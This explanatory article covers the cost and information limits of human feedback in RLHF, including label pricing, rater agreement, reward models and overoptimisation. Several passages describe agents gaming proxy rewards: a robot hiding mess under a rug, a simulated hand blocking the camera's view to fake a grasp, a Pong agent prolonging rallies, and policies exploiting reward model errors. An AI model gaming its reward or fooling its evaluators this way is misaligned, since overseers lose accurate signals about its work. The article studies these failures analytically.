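# Scarce human feedback as a limit on learning from human judgements

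## What human judgements are used for and why they run short

Learning from human judgements is a family of methods for training AI systems on tasks that have no formula for success, such as writing a good answer to a question. A computer can check whether code runs and prints the right line, and a system can practise against that check millions of times. No such check exists for an explanation of a blood test that has to be correct, clear to a worried patient and frank about what the doctor does not yet know. People can usually tell a good explanation from a bad one, so developers collect their judgements and train the system on them. But people are slow, cost money and are often wrong, so the number and quality of judgements developers can collect limit what systems can learn from them.

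The need for human judgements is clearest in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. A designer normally supplies a reward function, a rule that turns each outcome into a number for the system to maximise. In a game the rule can be the score, but the right rule is much less obvious for a household robot or a car in city traffic, the two examples given in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Hand-written rules also go wrong in ways their designers did not foresee. One game-playing agent in the survey learned to leave the game early because doing so avoided further negative rewards.

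### From choices to a training signal

A person can help a system learn in several ways. She can write an answer herself, which gives the system a demonstration, or record of a person doing the task. She can rate an answer that the system wrote, say from 1 to 7. Or she can make a comparison by reading two answers and saying which is better. Ratings and comparisons are both labels, meaning single pieces of evaluative input from a person. A demonstration contains more detail than a label, but it requires someone who can do the task well. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that labels are much easier to give, and that the person giving them need not be anywhere near the best at the task. For example, many people who could not write a decent sonnet can tell which of two is better.

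Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns labels into a training signal in three steps. Developers first collect comparisons by asking people to choose between pairs of the system's outputs. Next they fit a reward model, a separate model that predicts how a person would rate an output. Then they train the policy, the model that produces the outputs. The policy generates new answers, most of which no person reads. The reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

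In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that the scheme could work with modern neural networks. Non-experts compared pairs of short clips of an agent playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot. The agent had no access to the true reward function, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment.

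The second step needs a way to get from choices to numbers, since a person who picks answer y over answer y′ has given neither of them a score. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every output has a score r, and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one output to the other:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

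The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the first answer about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give about 73%.

Developers fit the scores by adjusting the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if she chose the second, so a surprising label changes the scores more than an expected one. The formula also treats disagreement between people as closeness in quality. If half the labellers prefer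 a blunt answer and half a gentle one, the two answers end up with equal scores, just as they would if nobody could tell them apart.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from human demonstrations and infers the reward the person was pursuing. For example, a driver who slows down at every school gate gives some evidence that she cares about the children as well as arriving on time.

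*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. A person splits a hard question into easier ones and answers it with the help of copies of the current model. Developers then train the model to reproduce those answers, and the improved model helps with harder questions in the next round.

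### Why a stock of judgements goes stale

Much machine learning uses data that people label once and everybody shares. When annotators have sorted a million photographs into cats, dogs and lorries, many research groups can train models on the result, and the labelling cost per model falls towards zero. Judgements of a system's behaviour do not work like this, as Paul Christiano, one of the originators of RLHF, explained in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment.

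Christiano's example is a system that answers questions. Developers could pay people to write a reusable set of model answers, but he saw several problems with training on them. A good answer that differs from the human one gets no credit unless developers add some measure of similarity, and such measures are crude. The training also pushes the system to answer as a person would, when it might do better otherwise, for instance by using stiff, formulaic wording where that is the clearest it can manage, or by admitting that it doesn't know some piece of common sense that every human annotator knows. And once the system is holding whole conversations, users will react to its peculiar mistakes with questions and corrections that rarely occur between two people, so the human-written answers will be of little help in training it to respond.

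Having people score the system's own answers instead mostly avoids these difficulties, but it adds a new expense. The space of possible answers is so large that a second system would give different answers and need its own scores. Even the first system needs new scores, because training changes it and it starts to produce answers that nobody has scored. Researchers call judgements on a system's own fresh output on-policy feedback, and developers have to keep buying it for as long as training goes on. Agents that act in a complicated environment raise a similar problem, since each agent's actions lead it into different situations.

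This argument shows that old labels lose value, but not that they become worthless. How fast they lose value surely depends on what they are about. A preference for a true answer over a false one should be of some use for the next model too, while a preference between two verbal tics that only one model had will not be.

Christiano's first remedy was to train an evaluator alongside the system to predict people's ratings, which is the job of the reward model in RLHF. He also saw an advantage in comparisons over absolute scores. Graders should become stricter as a system improves, so developers would have to keep adjusting a scale of scores, but they could use the same model of comparisons throughout. The Arbital essay also describes an unusual kind of scarcity, in which a developer may have plenty of ordinary labelled data but lack labels on what the system is doing now. Christiano thought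 the expense of human feedback was already holding up alignment research. One example was training systems to explain their own behaviour, because the right explanation may depend on the system that gives it, and developers could not then rely on an existing set of explanations.

### Scalable oversight in its original sense

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists the same difficulty as a research problem and calls it scalable oversight. In the situation it describes, the designer knows the correct objective, or at least has a way of evaluating it, such as asking a person, but evaluating it is too expensive to do often. The system may then behave harmfully because it extrapolates badly from the few evaluations it gets.

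"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its designers care about how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody will spend those hours after every training episode, so training has to rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user looks pleased on walking in or whether any dirt is visible. These signals mostly agree with the judgement the user would reach after a full inspection, but they stop agreeing when the robot sweeps the mess under the rug.

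The phrase has since taken on a wider meaning. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who has worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, uses it in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* for methods in which AI helps people evaluate AI. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which Leike co-wrote, describes the original 2016 problem as how to train a reinforcement learning agent with sparse human feedback.

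Amodei and colleagues also turned the problem into one that researchers could experiment on, called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which they took from an earlier essay by Christiano. An agent works through many episodes of a task and receives its reward on only a small fraction of them, but its performance counts on every episode. In one version, the episodes with a reward are chosen at random. In another, the agent can request the reward on the episodes where it would learn most from it. The simplest approach is to run an ordinary algorithm on only the episodes with a reward, but this makes learning very slow. The goal is to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if every episode had come with a reward.

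The unlabelled episodes can help because they still contain information about how the environment works and let the agent find proxies. The cleaning robot might discover that a user's reply to "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation quite well, and later that visible dirt predicts the reply. It then needs very few detailed evaluations, provided it also learns when each proxy holds.

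Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and giving the agent its reward on only a random 10% of episodes. They expected this to succeed because the reward in such problems has so little structure. The next tests would use Atari games, with the on-screen score as the proxy for reward. In one harder variant, the agent could alter the displayed score without changing the real one. They also hoped that reliable but rare evaluations would discourage an agent from sweeping mess under the rug, since hiding the mess breaks the link between the user's reaction and the true reward, but this depends on the evaluator checking under the rug.

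RLHF fits this description because developers use the labelled outputs to fit the reward model and the unlabelled ones to improve the policy. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this division as a natural form of semi-supervised learning, a term that has become less common even though the setting is still as common as before.

### What a budget buys

One line of arithmetic governs all of these methods:

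number of labels × cost per label = budget

The cost of a label is roughly the labeller's hourly pay multiplied by the time she takes, and both vary widely. In September 2026 the Swedish business site Dagens PS, in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, reported average pay of $31 an hour for people who train AI models, with $12 to $25 for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance. These figures call for some caution because they were compiled from job sites by Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits experts for AI laboratories. Real pay at the bottom can be far lower, and Dagens PS also mentions workers who reported wages as low as about €3 an hour.

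At the top end, recruiters in October 2026 offered attorneys $400 an hour, specialists in condensed matter physics $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). These advertised rates do not show how many people earn them.

The time per label matters as much as the rate. A quick comparison of two chatbot answers might take a couple of minutes. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote sample questions, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of the standards that made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours. Laboratories pay for such lists because financial analysis and advertising copy have no objective test, and a written standard is the nearest substitute.

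The table shows what $100,000 in wages would buy at three points on this range. The doctor's rate is the midpoint of the $110 to $250 that Mercor advertises, and the other rates come from the figures above. The times are assumptions.

| Labeller | Pay per hour | Time per label | Cost per label | Labels for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI trainer | $31 | 2 minutes | about $1 | about 97,000 |
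| Doctor | $180 | 30 minutes | $90 | about 1,100 |
| Attorney at the top advertised rate | $400 | 3 hours | $1,200 | about 83 |

Laboratories are buying a lot of the expensive kind of human judgement. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. These figures come from a financial document that the technology outlet The Information reported on and that 茄子 (2026) summarised in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, which would be about $410 million for the half-year. At the average rate of $111 an hour given on Mercor's site, that would pay for about 3.7 million hours of work, or about 3,500 people working full time for six months. Demand is still spreading.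 The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company wants an Asian office in 2027, partly to sell to Chinese developers.

These sums are small compared with spending on computing. Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* that Anthropic alone spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same six months, about sixteen times what all the model developers together paid Mercor. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic's figure includes running its models for customers and Mercor has large rivals, one of which, Surge AI, has passed a billion dollars in revenue. Still, it suggests that the leading laboratories could afford more expert labels than they get. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, puts demand at three to four times what his company can supply. He has an obvious interest in saying so,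 but a rate of $400 an hour also suggests that experts are scarce. Laboratories seeking expert judgement can therefore run short of qualified people before they run short of money. Smaller developers and academic groups are limited first by their budgets. Kwon (2023), in the Stanford doctoral thesis *Scaling human feedback*, called existing ways of collecting feedback unsustainable because of their cost and the effort and knowledge they demand.

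With a fixed budget, a developer can end up with too few labels or with poor ones. Careful labels are expensive, so there are few of them, and the reward model has to extrapolate to the cases they don't cover. Quick labels are plentiful, but tired or hurried readers prefer the answer that sounds right, and the reward model learns to predict that preference. Clients can easily shift between careful and quick labelling, and they do. A contractor in bianet's *Humans in the machine* described a project for a leading laboratory on which the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over, while the workforce tripled. Whatever the client intended, these changes buy more labels per dollar with less thought in each.

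For hard enough tasks, spending more on each label stops helping too. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike said that laboratories can pay people to answer labelling questions because the questions are not too hard for now, but that this will eventually change. AI systems are attempting harder tasks, while the difficulty that people can reliably evaluate stays about the same. As this gap widens, a good label takes more hours and so costs more, until an unaided person cannot produce one at all.

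## How much a single judgement tells the learner

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it can carry at most one bit of information. A bit is what a learner gains from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If the reward model already predicts the choice with 90% confidence, the label adds only about 0.47 bits on average. A comparison between a good answer and gibberish adds almost nothing.

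Mistakes by the rater reduce the amount further. Suppose that one of two answers really is better, that the learner has no idea which, and that the rater picks the wrong one with probability e. Her label then carries

1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

A rater who never errs gives a full bit, and one who guesses at random (e = 0.5) gives none. The loss is steep at first, so a rater who is wrong 10% of the time gives only 0.53 bits.

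Researchers can't observe the error rate e directly without an answer key, but they can measure how often two raters agree. If their errors are independent, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². An agreement rate of 0.73 therefore implies an e of about 0.16. The entropy H(0.16) is about 0.64 bits, so each label provides about 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 bits. Finding the best of 1,000 answers takes about 10 bits, so it needs at least 28 comparisons, even with perfectly chosen questions.

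Agreement of 73% is fairly typical. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) collected rates of 63% to 77% from three RLHF projects published between 2020 and 2022. On the same assumptions, these rates correspond to about 0.20 to 0.44 bits per label. Newer figures look similar. For *SpeechCritic* (2026), three raters at a time chose the better of two spoken translations. The counts of unanimous and split votes imply that pairs of raters agreed 73% of the time for English–Japanese and 65% for English–Spanish.

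Many researchers report kappa, which corrects the agreement rate for the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025) reports values between 0.41 and 0.45 for choices between captions. The correction matters when one answer is much more common than the others. In a check reported in *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 97.75% of their judgements, but they gave the same answer so often that 97.77% agreement was expected by chance. Kappa was therefore slightly below zero, and the high agreement was no evidence that they could spot the exceptions.

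Part of the disagreement comes from people changing their own judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which people chose between chatbot answers to their own questions, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". These are small numbers, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change, but the inconsistency led the researchers to drop the slight preferences, which left 291 usable pairs out of 821 judgements.

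A rating on a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits, more than a comparison between two items, but people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where raters judged aesthetic quality, each rater's average score fell somewhere between 2.30 and 3.65. One rater used the extreme scores 10% of the time and another used them 81% of the time. The raters' rankings agreed better when they compared pairs than when they gave scores.

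In exchange for this consistency, a comparison leaves out how much better the preferred answer is. Casper and colleagues give the example of a rater who always values one action at 1 and values another at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest. She will prefer the first action in most comparisons, although the second is worth 4 on average.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

The figure of 0.36 bits assumes that raters err independently. If they do, a developer can improve accuracy by collecting several labels for each pair and taking the majority. When each rater is wrong 16% of the time, the majority of three is wrong about 7% of the time and the majority of five about 3%, but this takes three or five times as much human effort per pair.

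Majority voting fails when most raters make the same mistake. Suppose an answer states a false claim in an authoritative tone, and 60% of raters prefer it for that reason. A majority of a three-person panel will choose it about 65% of the time, and a majority of a 101-person panel about 98% of the time, so extra labels only make the wrong result look more certain. The agreement rate doesn't reveal the problem, because raters who are misled in the same way agree with each other. If every rater were misled, agreement would be 100% and the formula above would assign a full bit to each label.

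Casper and colleagues distinguish three reasons why well-meaning raters give bad labels: carelessness, incomplete information, and tasks that are too hard for them. Careless mistakes come from boredom, haste and fatigue, and companies encourage them by paying per example. Many of these errors are random, so a second opinion helps. Others are systematic. For example, a rater checking whether a text breaks any rules may come to favour evasive, uninformative answers, and her colleagues may do the same.

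Raters who see the same incomplete facts will almost inevitably make the same errors. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, people judged flat images of a simulated robotic hand to train it to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping from that angle. Every rater saw the same view, so adding raters would not have corrected the error, but a second camera would have helped.

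The last group of errors remains even when the rater has all the information and plenty of time. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people with no time limit searched model-written summaries for mistakes and missed more than half of the critical ones. They think carelessness and incomplete information can be fixed within RLHF, but that tasks too hard for the rater call for a different method. They also admit that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of problem. A rater who cannot find a flaw in an hour might find it in a week, in which case the obstacle is partly the cost of the rater's time.

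Even careless ratings may be less random than they look. For *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for people who had scored the same or nearly the same material more than once. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help with sabotaging a reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another. Symmetric errors would cancel out in the average, but in the dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of annotators gave scores about 13 points lower than the rest. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

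The consistent annotators were not necessarily right. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could account for part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering the labels would produce a better reward model. Their result does show that a developer's choice of which annotators to exclude can change what the system learns about harm, so the choice is more than routine data cleaning.

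### Close pairs and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that raters may split evenly between two answers for two different reasons. The answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few raters notice. The second could easily happen when a subtly wrong medical answer appears next to a correct one. The Bradley–Terry fit treats both kinds of split as a tie in quality.

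Xing borrows from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of informing themselves. A rater checks an answer until more checking no longer seems worth the trouble. The theory suggests the following equation, which Xing then adopts as an assumption:

ℓ = η + βΔ, with P(rater chooses the first answer) = σ(ℓ)

Here Δ is the difference in quality that the rater would see after careful thought. The multiplier β measures how strongly this difference affects her choice, and is never negative. The default η covers everything that pushes her towards one answer regardless of its quality, such as its position on the screen or a confident tone. The usual Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which η is 0 and β is 1 for every pair.

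When two answers differ by only Δ = 0.1 and raters are fully attentive (β = 1), they choose the better answer 52.5% of the time. They choose it just as often when the difference is twenty times as large (Δ = 2) but their attention is only β = 0.05, because the product of the two is still 0.1. The labels look identical, although a developer could safely ignore the first pair and ought to worry about the second.

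The information in a label shrinks with the square of β, so a learner needs many more labels when attention is low. Finding out which of two answers is better when they differ by δ takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) labels, and no number is enough at β = 0. With δ = 0.2 and full attention, raters choose the better answer 55% of the time. Under Xing's bound, any method needs at least about 81 labels to bring the risk of a wrong verdict down to 5%, and a simple majority vote needs about 270. At a tenth of the attention, both numbers grow a hundredfold, to 8,100 and 27,000. Judging one pair by majority vote would then use more than a quarter of the 97,000 quick labels that $100,000 buys.

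The learner can get the order wrong even when most raters get it right. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true qualities are 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, so the majority is correct on every pair. This could happen if B and C are nearly identical drafts, so that the flaw in C stands out, while A takes a different approach and is hard to compare with either.

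With Bradley–Terry scores, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. On the scale of ℓ, the votes give gaps of 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C, which would imply 2.4 for A over C, but the observed gap is only 0.4. No set of scores fits all three gaps, so training produces a compromise. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, A scores about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C zero. B's large margin over C raises its score above A's, so a policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer B. Even a million more votes in the same proportions would not change the scores.

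The choices alone don't determine the quantities in the equation, so a more flexible model would not be enough to solve the problem. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, so that ℓ is about 0.4. A could be slightly better, with raters paying full attention (Δ = 0.4, β = 1). A could also be far better, with raters paying little attention (Δ = 4, β = 0.1). Or B could be better, with A merely sounding more assured (Δ = −1, β = 1, η = 1.4). Xing proves that for any quality scores, some choice of defaults reproduces the data exactly. Researchers call this a failure of identifiability, and a version of it also occurs in inverse reinforcement learning.

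The proof lets β and η vary from pair to pair more freely than they probably do in practice. A developer can randomise the order of the answers to cancel the effect of position, or use test pairs with a known flaw to estimate how often raters notice such flaws. But both remedies use information from outside the comparisons, which Xing says is necessary.

Xing also looked for the problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Xing then measured how much of the pattern in the votes no set of scores could reproduce, as with A, B and C above. The share was 4.2%, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

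The effect seems to be real but tiny. The best set of scores loses only about 0.003 bits per comparison, and less after a correction for noise. Counting ties as half a win for each side makes the result borderline significant or not significant. The votes also pool many visitors and many kinds of question, which can create such inconsistencies even when every voter is paying attention.

A more serious limitation of the test is that a good fit doesn't show that the scores measure quality. Xing shows that the votes still fit a single set of scores perfectly if raters pay equally little attention everywhere, or if they share a consistent taste for long or confident answers.

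The time a person takes to choose provides extra information, and labelling software can log it without asking anything more of the rater. In an older experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging bars is much simpler than judging essays, though, and a slow response to an essay may only mean that the rater reads slowly.

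### Getting more from each reading

A person who carefully compares two long answers spends most of her time reading, and by the end she knows much more than which one she prefers. Several groups have tried to collect some of this additional information. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators watched two videos of a robot at work and compared them on several criteria, some of which they had named themselves. Each label took less time on average than a single overall preference, because the annotator had to watch the videos only once for all the criteria.

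With step-by-step labels, a person marks each step of a solution instead of judging the whole. A single right-or-wrong verdict on a ten-step proof carries at most one bit. A label that gives the first wrong step, or "none", has eleven possible values and so can carry up to about 3.5 bits. The learner also doesn't have to work out which step was wrong.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) compared reward models trained on labels for each step of a solution with models trained on outcomes alone, using a set of difficult mathematics problems called MATH. The models trained on step labels did clearly better, and the best system solved 78% of a representative sample of the problems. The score is dated, but the comparison was influential. It also took a lot of human work, as the published dataset contains 800,000 step labels.

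Researchers have since tried to avoid most of that work. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes later projects that generate step labels automatically or train the step checker with formal verification tools. Outside mathematics, it is often unclear what makes a step correct. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a system that searches for documents before answering, with a language model labelling its steps. When the researchers labelled 50 of its runs by hand, they agreed with the model on 84% of the steps. A second audit, using a stronger model, found high agreement on final answers (kappa 0.82) but little on whether a passage of reasoning had added anything useful (kappa 0.12). Labels of the latter kind may add very little, even in large numbers.

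Written criticism can identify what is wrong as well as where. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) measured how long detailed feedback takes. Annotators read a source document and two long answers to a difficult question. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds on average. When they also highlighted good and bad passages and selected reasons from a checklist, the total was 455 seconds, only 9% more. Kappa for the plain choices was 0.47, which corresponds to agreement of about 73% if annotators chose each side equally often. By the earlier formula, each choice therefore provides less than 0.4 bits for seven minutes of careful reading.

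The language model then rewrote its answers one criticised passage at a time, and each rewrite gave a new training pair with the improved version as the preferred one. On average, 455 seconds of an annotator's time produced about ten such pairs. People rated the resulting model above one trained on plain choices, with Elo scores of 1634 and 1465, a gap that corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons.

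The number of pairs explains little of the gain. When CH-Wang and colleagues cut the rewritten pairs to the same number as the plain choices, the score fell only to 1620. The benefit seems to come from what each pair shows. Two independent answers differ in hundreds of ways, while an answer and its corrected version differ mainly in what the annotator complained about. The experiment was small, with four judges, 40 test questions and an 8-billion-parameter model, and the margin of error puts the gap anywhere from 4 to 247 points. The result is a good reason to try the method on larger models, but it gives little idea of how well the method would work there.

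Explaining a judgement can take much longer than making it. The evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) needed just under a minute to judge a chatbot's answer and about five more minutes to explain their reasoning aloud. In the time each explanation took, a developer could have collected about five more quick judgements. Explanations added relatively less time in CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment because the annotators ticked boxes instead of talking and had already spent seven minutes forming an opinion. Asking for reasons therefore seems worthwhile when the material is hard to judge, but doubtful when it is easy. Some developers save evaluators' time by having a model write the criticism, as *Text2Grad* (2025) did with GPT-4o, but then the information no longer comes from a person.

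The learner can also guess the reasons for a choice and ask the person to correct them. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tried this in *From Weights to Words* with about 900 people, who each made 20 choices between films or between responses to a moral dilemma. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what the choice suggested, for example that they liked emotional films, and could confirm or change them.

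The largest gain in accuracy needed no extra effort from the participants. It came from restricting the learner to ten considerations that a language model had listed as ones that might matter in each domain. This raised accuracy on new choices by 7 to 8 percentage points over using ten arbitrary dimensions. People's corrections then added 2.3 to 4.5 points for the dilemmas. For films, rating each consideration on a five-level scale added 2.6 points, while only keeping or deleting the statements added nothing measurable. The corrections helped most when the learner had only a few choices to learn from, and less as more came in.

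In the film experiment, participants who could only keep or delete statements still clearly preferred the profile built with their corrections, although it predicted their choices no better. A developer who asked them whether the extra questions had been worthwhile would have wrongly concluded that they were.

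## Reward models: stretching a few judgements over many training steps

Some systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than anybody could pay people to watch, so RLHF relies on the reward model to score nearly all of it. This works only to the extent that the reward model generalises from the labelled outputs to the rest. For language models, the reward model has already learned much of what it needs from earlier training. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction. Developers take a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text and replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network turns a prompt and an answer into a list of features, which has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. In the simplest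 version, the score is a weighted sum of these features, and fitting the weights to comparisons is an ordinary logistic regression. Because the model can already read, the labels only have to show which features people care about, although in practice developers usually adjust the whole network.

### Five hours of judgement for 900 hours of play

The networks in the experiment by Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, began untrained. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted in its environment and learned from the reward model's scores. Software picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and sent them to contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. The reward model learned from all the answers so far. A contractor could choose either clip, call them equal or say that she couldn't compare them, in which case the software discarded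 the pair.

The reward model gave every step of play a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula compared the totals for the two clips. In the Atari games a clip lasted 25 steps, so each choice helped set the scores of 50 steps. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. Their reward model averaged an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. The researchers used disagreement among the three networks to choose which clips to show people.

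On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more uneven. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so a run took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The method also worked where no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in under an hour.

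The details of the Atari runs fit the published claim that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The 5,500 pairs of clips contain at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million steps in a run. People saw about five hours of play out of more than 900.

Christiano and colleagues measured the effect of human error by repeating the runs with synthetic labels, which always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On most Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Possible reasons for the gap include mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and bursts of labelling that left too many labels on one stage of training. The worst result was in Q*bert, where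 the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

In two cases, human feedback worked better than labels from the true reward. Contractors judging a four-legged robot had instructions to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but contractors gave it credit for getting closer to one.

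Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, and that the computing for the same run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would gain little. That was reasonable for two-second clips that anybody can judge. But if a highly paid attorney provided the labels at $1,200 each, 5,500 comparisons would cost $6.6 million.

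### When the policy outruns the reward model

In one variation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The Pong agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of what mattered, and training maximised that part. They addressed this by collecting feedback on the agent's current behaviour throughout training.

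A milder form of the problem arises even when the reward model is right on average. Suppose it scores a thousand answers and makes a random error on each. The answer with the top score is probably good, but its score is probably also too high. With fewer labels the errors are larger, so error is likely to make up more of the top score. If the search for high scores goes on long enough, the answers can get worse while their scores improve, which researchers call overoptimisation.

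Measuring overoptimisation directly would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, always labelling the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They did this with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, a simpler method in which the language model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is picked.

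To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the original one. For each answer the new policy gives, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score, R:

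best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the data used to train it. Roughly, α measures how fast the answers improve at first, and β measures how strongly overoptimisation then makes them worse. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, or about the best of 150 answers, and the gain there would be one standard deviation of the gold score. Halving β would double both the distance to the peak and its height. With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy's score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline.

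Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, and it still held. Random error alone can't explain the shape of the curve. If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, answers with higher proxy scores are always better on average, but by less than the scores suggest. When quality and error vary equally, half of each extra point reflects better quality on average. For quality to fall, the errors must behave differently, for instance by growing as the policy moves away from the kind of answers in the labelled sample. The endless rallies in Pong look like this kind of error.

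RLHF usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence to keep the policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting point, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. The penalty can therefore keep a policy from going past the peak gold score, but raising that peak requires a better reward model.

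With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance, and optimising against them achieved correspondingly little. With more comparisons, they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, while training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

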